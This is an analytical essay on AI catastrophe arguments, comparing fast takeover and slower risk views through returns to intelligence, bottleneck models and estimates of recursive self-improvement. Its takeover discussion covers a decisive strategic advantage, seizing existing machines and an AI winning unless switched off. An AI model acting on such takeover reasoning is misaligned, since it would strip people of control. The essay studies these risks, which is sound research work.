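# Assumptions about returns to intelligence in fast and slow AI risk arguments

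## The fast takeover argument and its slower rivals

Some researchers expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to end in catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, but they disagree about how it would happen. In the best-known account, the fast takeover view, one AI system quickly improves itself and gains control over everyone else. Slower risk views leave out the sudden jump, the single system, or both, but still end in catastrophe. All of these arguments depend on assumptions about how much additional intelligence can achieve, how widely it applies, and how much power it brings. Writers who make these arguments seldom state how strong each assumption has to be.

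### A chain of five links

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) is a recent and blunt statement of the fast takeover view. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, has studied the subject for two decades. Stripped of its supporting detail, the argument is a chain:

1. Developers build an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work at about the level of a person.
2. The AI takes over the work of improving AI, and improves itself quickly.
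3. It becomes far more capable than people in every field, including science, business and war.
4. This superiority gives it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world against all opposition.
5. It uses that control for goals people do not share.

Links 2, 3 and 4 rest on beliefs about intelligence itself. Whether AI reaches human level depends instead on how technology develops, and whether its goals will be the wrong ones depends mostly on training. MIRI holds that present training methods shape how an AI behaves without determining its ultimate goals.

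Rapid self-improvement (link 2) requires strong returns to cognition, meaning that more or better thinking keeps producing gains instead of soon reaching limits. MIRI's reasons for expecting this are largely physical. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, whereas engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

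Superiority in every field (link 3) requires general competence, ability that carries over to many tasks, including ones the system never trained for. MIRI's evidence for this link is weaker. It cites AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go from scratch and surpassed every human player within three days, and it points out that computers have overtaken people in one task after another. But AlphaGo Zero could play only Go. The success of separate machines, each superhuman at its own task, is some reason to expect that machines could overtake people at any task, but a weaker reason to expect one machine to master them all.

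The decisive advantage (link 4) requires that intelligence convert easily into power. MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think at ten thousand times human speed and do about two hundred years of work each week. It argues that such a nation would beat its rivals for the same reason a modern army would beat a medieval one. MIRI grants that experiments would not speed up ten thousandfold, but replies that a fast thinker would plan around slow tests, as the designers of space probes do. *Paths to singleton*, a framework for comparing AI scenarios, assumes without argument that a more intelligent agent can exert more power over the world.

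### From Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

The self-improvement step in the fast takeover argument dates to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the mathematician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His definition includes general competence, but he also assumed strong returns to intelligence without saying so. Even if a machine can design a better one, the improvement could be small or slow to arrive, and later ones could be smaller still. Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, but he did not explain how a machine that was not docile would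 win.

That account came later, along with the strongest opposition to it, in a 2008 blog debate collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at MIRI, argued that an AI able to rewrite itself would be something new. Natural selection produced human brains and human brains produced science, but science has barely altered the brain. An AI that fully understood its own code could change the system doing the designing, so each improvement would increase its ability to make the next. The debaters called the resulting surge "foom". In a live rematch in 2011, Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe a small team that has a few deep insights and whose project outgrows the rest of the world.

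Robin Hanson, an economist, understood the claim to be that one AI could grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in roughly a week, going from unimportant to able to take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that this was too fast. He said the approach to the critical point might take years, and that the AI would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, with more improvement to follow. He thought the argument would work as well with a two-year surge as with a one-week surge. The fast takeover view therefore depends on whether one project can advance faster than everyone else can catch up or respond, rather than on the surge taking a single weekend, as in popular retellings.

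Hanson doubted this. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he pointed out that the growth rate of the world's overall capacity has jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times in the last few million years, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Dozens of other new factors had no such effect, and the gains spread more equally with each jump. An AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be one more new factor, and Hanson saw little reason to expect it to cause a jump when those others had not. Three events are little evidence for a forecast, and Hanson called the resulting expectation useful but weak. Yudkowsky preferred two other precedents, the origin of natural selection and the origin of the human mind, and much of the debate was about which comparison to trust.

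The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its textbook form in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on speed, Bostrom models the growth of a system's intelligence as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

where optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists that effort. Bostrom expects effort to rise as AI nears human level and investors take notice, and to rise much faster after what the book calls the crossover, the point beyond which the system itself does most of the work of improving it. The guide shows with a homely example how far off a crossover can be. Suppose Google made its search engine 10 percent faster to use. Its own staff might spend half a percent of their working time searching, so the company would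 recover 0.05 percent of that time for its next improvement. Feedback exists, but it is tiny. Bostrom nonetheless thought it likely that AI would pass from human level to superintelligence in anything from minutes to years. The guide's author did not find the argument convincing, and singled out as its most disputed step the assumption that, at human level, either explosive growth or the crossover is already close.

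In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, rely less on self-improvement. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think that even an AI only as capable as a moderately gifted human genius would defeat humanity, because it could copy itself almost at once, think faster than people, work without rest and keep all its copies on one goal. This version of the argument depends far more on link 4. A vastly superior mind might prevail even if each gain in intelligence brought only modest power, but an AI at the level of a human genius would have to win through numbers, speed and coordination against people who already hold the territory and the weapons.

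### Slower routes to catastrophe

Four families of argument give up some part of this picture.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has defended the view that takeoff will be gradual, with AI transforming the economy before any system is superintelligent. In this scenario, as in his essay *What failure looks like*, things go wrong because society has by then handed important work to systems that pursue the wrong targets.

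In Eric Drexler's picture of AI services, many separate systems each do a limited job, and together they speed up AI research without any one of them improving itself. Disaster would have to come from the systems as a group, or from the people using them.

In arguments about competing systems, the danger comes from competitive pressure, the incentive to keep deploying AI because rivals who do so gain an advantage. In Andrew Critch's Production Web, automated industries maximize output until they use up things people need to live.

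In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over companies and states as AI does more and more of the work that once gave them a say in how these are run. This doesn't require a contest between AI and people.

### Speed, number and manner

"Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it, but people often use "fast takeoff" to mean the whole fast takeover view. This usage combines three separate questions: how quickly capability rises, how many systems lead at the end, and how control passes from people to AI.

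Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Christiano uses "slow" differently. In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted and disputed in 2021, Christiano wrote that the main disagreement is about what happens before superintelligence, not after it. In his view, slow takeoff means that AI has a larger impact on the world sooner, because weaker systems matter first. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect the large effects to arrive at a later date. Christiano still thinks an intelligence explosion like the one Good described is very likely.

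How fast AI takes off is a separate question from how many leaders emerge. An outcome is unipolar if one system or actor ends up in control, and multipolar if several of comparable power remain and none dominates. The motion in the 2011 debate was about the number of leaders, specifically whether those who first reached an intelligence explosion would come to dominate more of the world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. Speed affects the answer. In a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Christiano observed that even a 10,000-fold gain in productivity would leave a team with a billion-dollar budget producing only a modest fraction of world output, and he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless its capabilities changed very fast. But speed alone does not determine the outcome. Critch has sketched a surge lasting months in which capabilities spread between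 projects, so that several systems become superintelligent together and divide the Earth among themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has described the opposite case, a soft takeoff that one winner eventually dominates.

*Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, an informal wiki page, sorts the main positions along these lines, with question marks where its writer was guessing:

| Position | Intelligence explosion? | One project suddenly far ahead of all others combined? | One project able to take control? |
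|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano | Yes | No | No |
| Kokotajlo | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hanson | No? | No | No |
| Drexler | No? | No | No? |

Four of the five reject the sudden lead, yet they differ on whether there will be an explosion and whether anyone will win outright.

An AI might seize power in one planned strike, or people might gradually give it power through a long series of convenient delegations. The first route involves a decisive strategic advantage, but an actor can have such an advantage without using it. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a blog post on a forecast of rapid AI progress, compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons in the late 1940s, when the United States had a lead that would vanish once the Soviet Union built its own bomb, and let it lapse. Even that lead may not have been decisive. One commenter in Grace's discussion thought that losing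 a few cities would not have crippled a Soviet Union that had recovered from the German invasion. Some violent catastrophes would not require a decisive advantage at all, since an AI could destroy civilization and itself in the same attack without ever having controlled anything.

### Testing an argument by removal

We can find out what an argument depends on by removing or weakening one belief, keeping the rest, and checking whether the argument still leads to catastrophe. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, which defends Yudkowsky and Soares's book against a critic, applies a version of this test. It argues that the core case does not depend on rapid self-improvement. On its account, the book's fictional scenario deliberately uses AIs that cannot improve themselves much and that become vastly superintelligent only well after humanity has lost power, so the catastrophe does not require Link 2.

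If a conclusion survives the removal of one assumption, that result needs careful interpretation, because another assumption may support the same conclusion. MIRI argues that machines would pull far ahead of people through self-improvement, and also that they would do so without it, since computers tend to outperform people soon after they can do a task at all. The conclusion survives if either reason is removed, so testing whether it depends on strong returns to cognition of some kind requires removing both. Weakening an assumption can also reveal more than removing it. An argument about competing systems may not depend on superhuman genius but still require AI to reach parity, doing a job about as well as a person at equal or lower cost. That is also an assumption about what machine intelligence can achieve, though a far more modest one than the fast takeover view requires.

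## Three things that "returns to intelligence" can mean

"Returns to intelligence" can refer to three relationships. Task returns are how much performance on a task improves when more or better thinking goes into it and the other inputs stay fixed. Reinvestment returns are how much further AI improves when AI's own thinking goes into improving AI. Power returns are how much more control over resources and other actors comes from more or better thinking. The fast takeover argument depends on high reinvestment returns for rapid self-improvement and high power returns for a decisive strategic advantage. We often can't learn much about one kind of return from evidence about another.

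### High returns of one kind, low returns of another

Mathematics has high task returns and, so far, low power returns. In a 2026 essay republished by Asia Times, the economics writer Noah Smith noted that an AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, while people went on commuting and collecting their paychecks. The disproof gave nobody control over territory, money or other people.

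Reinvestment returns can be high where task returns are low. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei points out that particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. An AI that doubled its own abilities every month by rewriting its software would, after a year, still be waiting for the same data as everyone else, unless it had found a way to get a bigger accelerator built sooner.

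A small improvement at a task can also bring a large gain in resources. For example, a trading firm whose computers react a millisecond faster than its rivals' may win most of the trades that depend on being first.

Power returns don't guarantee reinvestment returns either. Amodei suggests that Srđa Popović, who helped topple the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević, had skills with high returns to intelligence. An AI with those skills might bring down governments without being any better at designing AI.

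### Diminishing returns, ceilings and human level

Returns diminish when each equal addition of intelligence brings a smaller gain than the last. They are bounded when the total gain has a ceiling. Gains must eventually shrink as the total approaches a ceiling, but they can also shrink when there is no ceiling. For example, the square root of a number grows more and more slowly as the number rises, yet it eventually exceeds any limit.

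Returns can diminish severely even without a fixed ceiling, as in forecasting a chaotic system, where small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring today's conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by about ten days, and measuring them a million times more precisely extends it by about twenty.

Where there is a ceiling, it may lie close to human ability or far above it. An attentive child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against that child. Chess also has a ceiling, because nobody can improve on perfect play, but it lies well above the best human players, since computers already play much better than they do. Diminishing or even bounded returns therefore don't imply that machines will stay near human level.

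### Amodei's limiting factors

Economists use "marginal returns" for the extra output that one more unit of an input brings when the others stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed asking the same question about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with this task, and how soon? He listed five things that limit the answer:

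- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **The need for data.** Where the facts are missing, as in particle physics, cleverness cannot supply them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, clinical trials, habits and governments slow down changes that would work technically.
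- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum of energy.

Amodei still expects high returns in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. One of his reasons is that the same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Another is that many could have been made sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. He concludes that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, though he doubts it could deliver 100 years of progress in one year.

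This evidence is suggestive, but hindsight makes it look stronger than it is. We know CRISPR worked, so it looks like an idea a smarter person would have had in 1990. To measure the return to intelligence, we would also need to count the ideas that looked equally good in 1990 but failed, since a smarter researcher without new data might have pursued those too.

Amodei expects intelligence to help less with the economy. He doubts that an AI could centrally plan a whole economy, because the system may be too complex and too much depends on human cooperation. He also wrote that AI would probably improve AI, but that factors other than intelligence would limit the effect on the rest of science.

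Amodei's 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, does not repeat the five factors. He reports that AI already writes much of Anthropic's code and speeds up work on the next models. He says this loop may be only one or two years from one generation of AI building the next by itself, and he worries that the leader could gain a "runaway advantage". He also thinks a data center holding the equivalent of 50 million geniuses would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

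The two essays are compatible if we distinguish the three kinds of return. Amodei still expects delays in the wider world. He writes that many social effects may come a few years after the technology, and that slow adoption by businesses "merely" buys time. These delays limit task returns, while a runaway lead depends on reinvestment returns and a takeover depends on power returns. A company could pull far ahead of its rivals in AI while cancer trials still took years.

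One of the five limits also depends on what the AI wants. Amodei's first essay was about the benefits of AI that shares human goals, and he noted that such an AI would not want to break laws or harm people to achieve its goals. A hostile AI would be willing to do both, so it would not wait for a clinical trial just because the rules required one, although human institutions could still resist it.

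### A formula for bottlenecks

Economists have a standard way to describe inputs that depend on each other. Let I stand for intelligence and K for everything else that production needs, such as machines, materials and laboratories. Output Y is then

Y = (aK^ρ + (1−a)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight K has. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and enough intelligence can make up for any shortage of machines. As ρ falls, the scarcer input matters more. When ρ is far below zero, output depends almost entirely on the scarcer input.

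Take a = 0.5, ρ = −1 and K = 1. The formula simplifies to

Y = 2I / (I + 1)

With I = 1, output is 1. Raising intelligence tenfold brings output to 1.8, and raising it a hundredfold brings it to 1.98. Even unlimited intelligence would only double output to 2, because K has not changed.

When ρ is 0, the formula becomes √(KI), so with K = 1 output is the square root of I. A hundred times the intelligence gives ten times the output. Returns still diminish, but output has no ceiling. The table shows results for values of ρ between these two cases, with a = 0.5 and K = 1 throughout.

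| ρ | Output at I = 1 | I = 10 | I = 100 | I = 10,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.9998 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4 |
| −0.1 | 1 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 36 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

Any value of ρ below zero produces a ceiling, but at −0.1 the ceiling is more than a thousand times the starting output. Up to a tenfold increase in intelligence, output at that value is almost the same as it would be with no ceiling. Data from the early stages of AI therefore might not show whether returns are bounded, and for most purposes the height of the ceiling matters more than its existence.

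### How strong are the bottlenecks?

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, applies this kind of formula to research. He treats a research project as a large set of tasks, some for people and some for machines. Progress depends on the share of tasks machines can do, how well they do them, and an exponent θ that plays the same role as ρ above. A laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money between people and machines to get the fastest progress.

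Suppose θ is −1 and machines take a third of the budget, roughly the non-labor share of research spending in official American and international figures. If the machines became infinitely good at what they already do, research would go 2.25 times as fast. Two equal gains multiply to give this number. Machine tasks cause a third of the drag on progress, so removing that drag makes research 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can also spend its machine budget on people instead, which makes research 1.5 times as fast again. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, and the rest need equipment like microscopes and particle accelerators, the limit falls to 1.44 times.

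Letting AI take over human tasks makes far more difference. With the same starting budget, infinitely capable AI that takes over 25 percent of the human tasks can speed up research at most fourfold. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over slightly more than half of them, and at 90 percent the limit is 225-fold. These figures describe the initial speed-up, and later gains will be smaller if discoveries get harder to find as a field advances.

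Amodei also hopes for a tenfold speed-up in biology, so his disagreement with the more cautious reading of Jones's model is about how many of a biologist's tasks AI can do. He expects AI to do nearly all of them, including designing experiments and directing laboratory robots or human assistants. But if an assistant still has to feed the mice, that counts as a human task in Jones's model, and it can still be the bottleneck. Jones expects enormous gains in fields that are almost entirely thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, and perhaps modest ones in drug development.

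An earlier study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor supports θ = −1. It estimated the exponent for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a median of about −1. But the study measured what happens when the people on a team vary, and machines may not combine with people the way people combine with each other. Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This is good evidence that vast improvement at a few tasks does little for a whole field, but weaker evidence about AI that improves at most tasks at once.

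Neuroscientist Konrad Kording and economist Ioana Marinescu extend the idea to the whole economy in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), a Brookings Institution working paper. They divide production into a physical sector and an intelligence sector. The intelligence sector covers work that someone could do remotely. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they take. Each sector uses labor and its own kind of capital, and a formula like the one above combines the two sectors' outputs.

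Their main result is that intelligence saturates if ρ is below zero. With physical production fixed, total output then approaches a ceiling however fast AI grows. There is no ceiling if ρ is above zero. In their baseline, ρ is −0.67 and the physical sector has a weight of 0.2. If both sectors start with an output of 1, these numbers put the ceiling at about eleven times the starting level, so an economy could still be transformed even if it saturates in this sense.

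The effect on wages depends on the same exponent. As AI takes over intelligence tasks, workers move into physical jobs. In the baseline, with AI capital fixed, wages first rise because cheaper intelligence makes everyone more productive, then fall as workers crowd into physical work. If AI capital also doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and then level off. In a third simulation, AI capital doubles every two years and ρ is 0.25, so intelligence can more easily replace physical production. Wages dip before automation is complete, but afterwards they can grow without limit.

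These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has directly measured ρ between the two sectors, so Kording and Marinescu borrow an estimate of how easily capital replaces labor in American manufacturing. They chose the weight of 0.2 to show a rise and fall in wages.

Their evidence for saturation is also mixed. They note that cognitive ability dips slightly among the very highest earners, and that a study of gifted children turned away two future Nobel laureates because their IQs were too low. These findings show that IQ predicts success imperfectly within the human range, but they don't show what happens beyond it. They also cite findings that research productivity has fallen as the number of researchers has grown. But hiring more researchers is different from having smarter ones, and the problems may have become harder. Their figures on generative AI, such as time savings of about 3 percent among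 Danish workers who used chatbots, come from much weaker systems than those of late 2026. Earlier computing provides stronger evidence, because computing power grew exponentially for decades while information technology added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth.

### Chollet's ceiling

In the economists' models, the limit comes from everything other than intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that intelligence itself has a limit. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, so a more intelligent system needs less experience to become equally good at an unfamiliar task. In a series of posts in March 2026, quoted by Smith in Asia Times, Chollet added, "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound." He compares raising it to making a ball rounder rather than building a tower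 higher, because once the ball is nearly round, further improvement hardly matters.

Chollet makes two claims here. The first, that intelligence has an upper limit, is much easier to defend. It is plausible if intelligence is the rate at which a learner turns experience into skill, because no learner can extract more information from its experience than the experience contains. The second is that people are already fairly close to the limit. He accepts that individuals fall short of it, and that machines will have other advantages, such as faster processing and perfect memory. But he thinks people can get most of these advantages by using tools.

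Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer some support for the second claim. They think that in many important areas chance limits performance and trained people are already near that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. They accept that AI far surpasses people at chess, but think relatively few real tasks are like chess in this respect. If they are right, the distance between people and the limit varies from task to task, so no single figure for it can settle the argument.

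A limit on efficiency also does not limit total achievement. A power station close to the maximum efficiency that physics allows can still produce more electricity by burning more fuel. Similarly, even if an AI learned no more efficiently than a person, it could read more, think faster and run many copies of itself. Smith adds that AI might gather the small, unwritten tricks that factory employees use, or exploit patterns too complicated for anyone to state. The latter would count against Chollet, because people with tools cannot pool knowledge that none of them can put into words.

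The dispute goes back to at least 2017, when Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, one response to the 2026 posts, the blogger Alex Towell agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity like height but calls the rest of Chollet's statement mostly wrong.

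A low ceiling would most weaken risk arguments that rely on MIRI's picture of an AI whose thinking is far better than ours in every field. It would do much less to weaken the version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which AI at the level of a human genius wins through speed, copying and coordination. It would not affect an argument that needs AI only to match humans, because a ceiling at human level still lets AI do a person's job.

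### Getting around the limits

Bottlenecks can also change. Amodei expects other factors to heavily limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but he expects AI to get around many of them over time. An AI could help build the bigger accelerator that physicists lack, or develop cell cultures that replace slow animal experiments.

In the formula, a new accelerator increases K. The ceiling in the worked example is always twice K, so if AI helps K grow by 10 percent a year, the ceiling also rises by 10 percent a year. Replacing animal experiments with faster methods raises ρ, because it makes intelligence a better substitute for other inputs. Kording and Marinescu accept that technology could turn physical tasks into virtual ones in this way, and that a large enough shift would remove the ceiling.

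How much this helps depends on how quickly it happens. According to Kording and Marinescu's figures, the price of AI for a given task halves about every six months, while American capital input grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1987 and 2024. They also find that robots are getting cheaper much more slowly than computing. Amodei argues that AI will speed up the development of robots and then control them. That may happen, but past growth in physical capital gives little reason to expect it within months. The possibility of workarounds is therefore a better argument for a large change over years than for a sudden one.

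An AI seeking power could take control of existing machines, which is faster than building new ones. The formula describes how much an economy can produce in total, but one actor can increase its share of K by taking from others, even if total output stays the same or falls.

Rivalry can also make small advantages matter a lot when they add up over many rounds. If one side has a 55 percent chance of winning each round of a contest, and the rounds are independent, it wins a best-of-101 match about 84 percent of the time and a best-of-1,001 match more than 99.9 percent of the time. Amodei argues similarly that even if cyberattack and cyberdefense are evenly matched as technologies, other countries may be unable to defend themselves against the one with the strongest AI.

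This reply to the argument from ceilings works only if the contest lasts for many rounds and one early loss does not finish the stronger player, as it might if people could switch the AI off. The advantage also has to persist. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses, for example, draw every game, however quickly one of them thinks. If people are close to the ceiling in some kind of contest, an AI will not win it through better judgment and would have to rely on speed, numbers or resources instead.

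## Whether smarter AI builds still smarter AI

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that Good's forecast depends on the returns to "cognitive reinvestment". Thinking can produce better algorithms or faster computers, which produce more or better thinking for the next round, and the returns are how much each round adds. Many technologies have some feedback of this kind. Engineers use today's computer chips to design tomorrow's, yet the chip industry has needed more and more researchers just to keep progress at the same rate. Good's forecast depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. In a simple model from economics, this depends on a single number, r.

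### The growth model

Let A be the quality of AI software, for instance how many copies of an AI a company can run on a fixed set of chips. Let E be the amount of research labor, whether people or machines supply it. The software then improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

The number λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers speed up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is below 1, the rate less than doubles, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The number β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas are to find as the software gets better. The larger β is, the more researchers it takes to keep the software improving by the same percentage each year.

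While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider what happens once AI does all of it. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate of the software is then

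(1/A) dA/dt = c A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. If λ is larger than β, better software grows faster, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller than β, progress continues but slows down. Researchers usually write this condition with the ratio r = λ/β, so that progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1.

If β = 1 and r = 1.2, each doubling of A takes 0.87 times as long as the last, because 2^(−0.2) is about 0.87. If r = 0.7 instead, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long. The table shows how these small differences build up.

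| Doubling of A | Length at r = 1.2 | Length at r = 1 | Length at r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0.87 | 1 | 1.23 |
| Fifth | 0.57 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Tenth | 0.29 | 1 | 6.5 |

At r = 1.2, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight times the length of the first. That can't happen, so r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. The progress made before then could amount to 6 to 16 years' worth at recent rates, according to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

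The value of r shows whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If β were 0.2 instead of 1, an r of 1.2 would make each doubling less than 3 percent shorter than the last. An r above 1 can therefore produce an acceleration too gradual to be called an explosion.

### How a small lead widens

The same equation bears on whether one AI project ends up far ahead of the rest. Suppose two projects follow it with β = 1, and the leader's software starts out twice as good as the follower's. One unit of time is how long the follower takes to double the quality of its software for the first time. The table shows how many times better the leader's software is at each time.

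| Units of time elapsed | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 9.8 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 76 | 2 | 1.4 |

The lead widens when r is above 1 and narrows when r is below 1. In every column, though, the follower reaches each level exactly one unit of time after the leader. A widening lead means the leader can do more and more in that one unit.

Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that models anyone can download are about four months behind the best closed ones. They also cite an estimate that software improvements double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months, so a four-month lag now amounts to less than one doubling. If progress were ten times faster, the same lag would amount to almost nine doublings, and the leader's software would be several hundred times more efficient.

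This calculation assumes that the two projects learn nothing from each other. Real companies learn from rivals by hiring their staff, reading their papers, studying their products and, in some cases, stealing. Fast copying could keep several projects close together even with r well above 1. But companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them, so rivals might have little to copy during a rapid surge. A project can also stay ahead with r below 1 if it has more chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect that rapid acceleration could turn fairly small differences in technical skill into large differences in capability and power.

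### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed AI doing all of AI research, so estimates of r come from years when people did the research. Researchers compare how fast research effort grew with how fast software improved. If effort doubled while software quality quadrupled, r would be 2.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three fields: computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so r could easily be below 1 in both.

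Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with these values, each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months.

The average value of λ, 1.40, is suspiciously high, though. It implies that doubling the number of researchers at a given moment would more than double progress, whereas economists usually expect crowding to keep λ at 1 or below. If we keep r the same but set λ to 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. The calculation also starts from today's pace and ignores any jump when AI takes over the research, which could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion words and word fragments a day, and that a day of expert research takes about 500,000. That would equal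 the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, provided that expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's systems.

Papers are also a poor measure of effort because ideas spread between fields. Many language models use a technique that owes much to computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves out that earlier work. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending. By this measure, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year while software efficiency grew about threefold, which gives an r of about 0.96.

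Other errors could push the estimates of r in either direction. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates too high. But most of them leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and that would make them too low. According to Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, a 2024 survey of the evidence by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho found that r could be above 1, but that the support for this was imperfect and mixed. Forethought estimates a roughly even chance that a software feedback loop would accelerate progress.

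The standard model is also limited because it includes only the number of researchers, while people who expect an intelligence explosion usually imagine researchers getting smarter. Infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote barely coherent text, could not do the work of one good scientist. If extra intelligence is worth much more than extra researchers, the usual estimates of r are too low. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models both effects, with better software letting each chip do more research and reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. But it leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training new models, which may be the most important limit.

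### How much research depends on computing power

AI researchers, human or artificial, need computing power to test their ideas. In a surge driven by software alone, the number of artificial researchers would multiply while the number of chips stayed about the same. Whether the surge could continue depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which the exponent ρ measures in the economists' formula for bottlenecks.

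Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If one easily replaces the other, companies should have bought much more computing power per employee. Whitfill and Wu found that when wages rose by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, computing power per employee rose by about 2.6 percent. Any figure above 1 means that extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, so an r above 1 would be enough for an explosion.

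Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments nearly as large as the latest models, so each experiment uses more computing power as models grow. The figure fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

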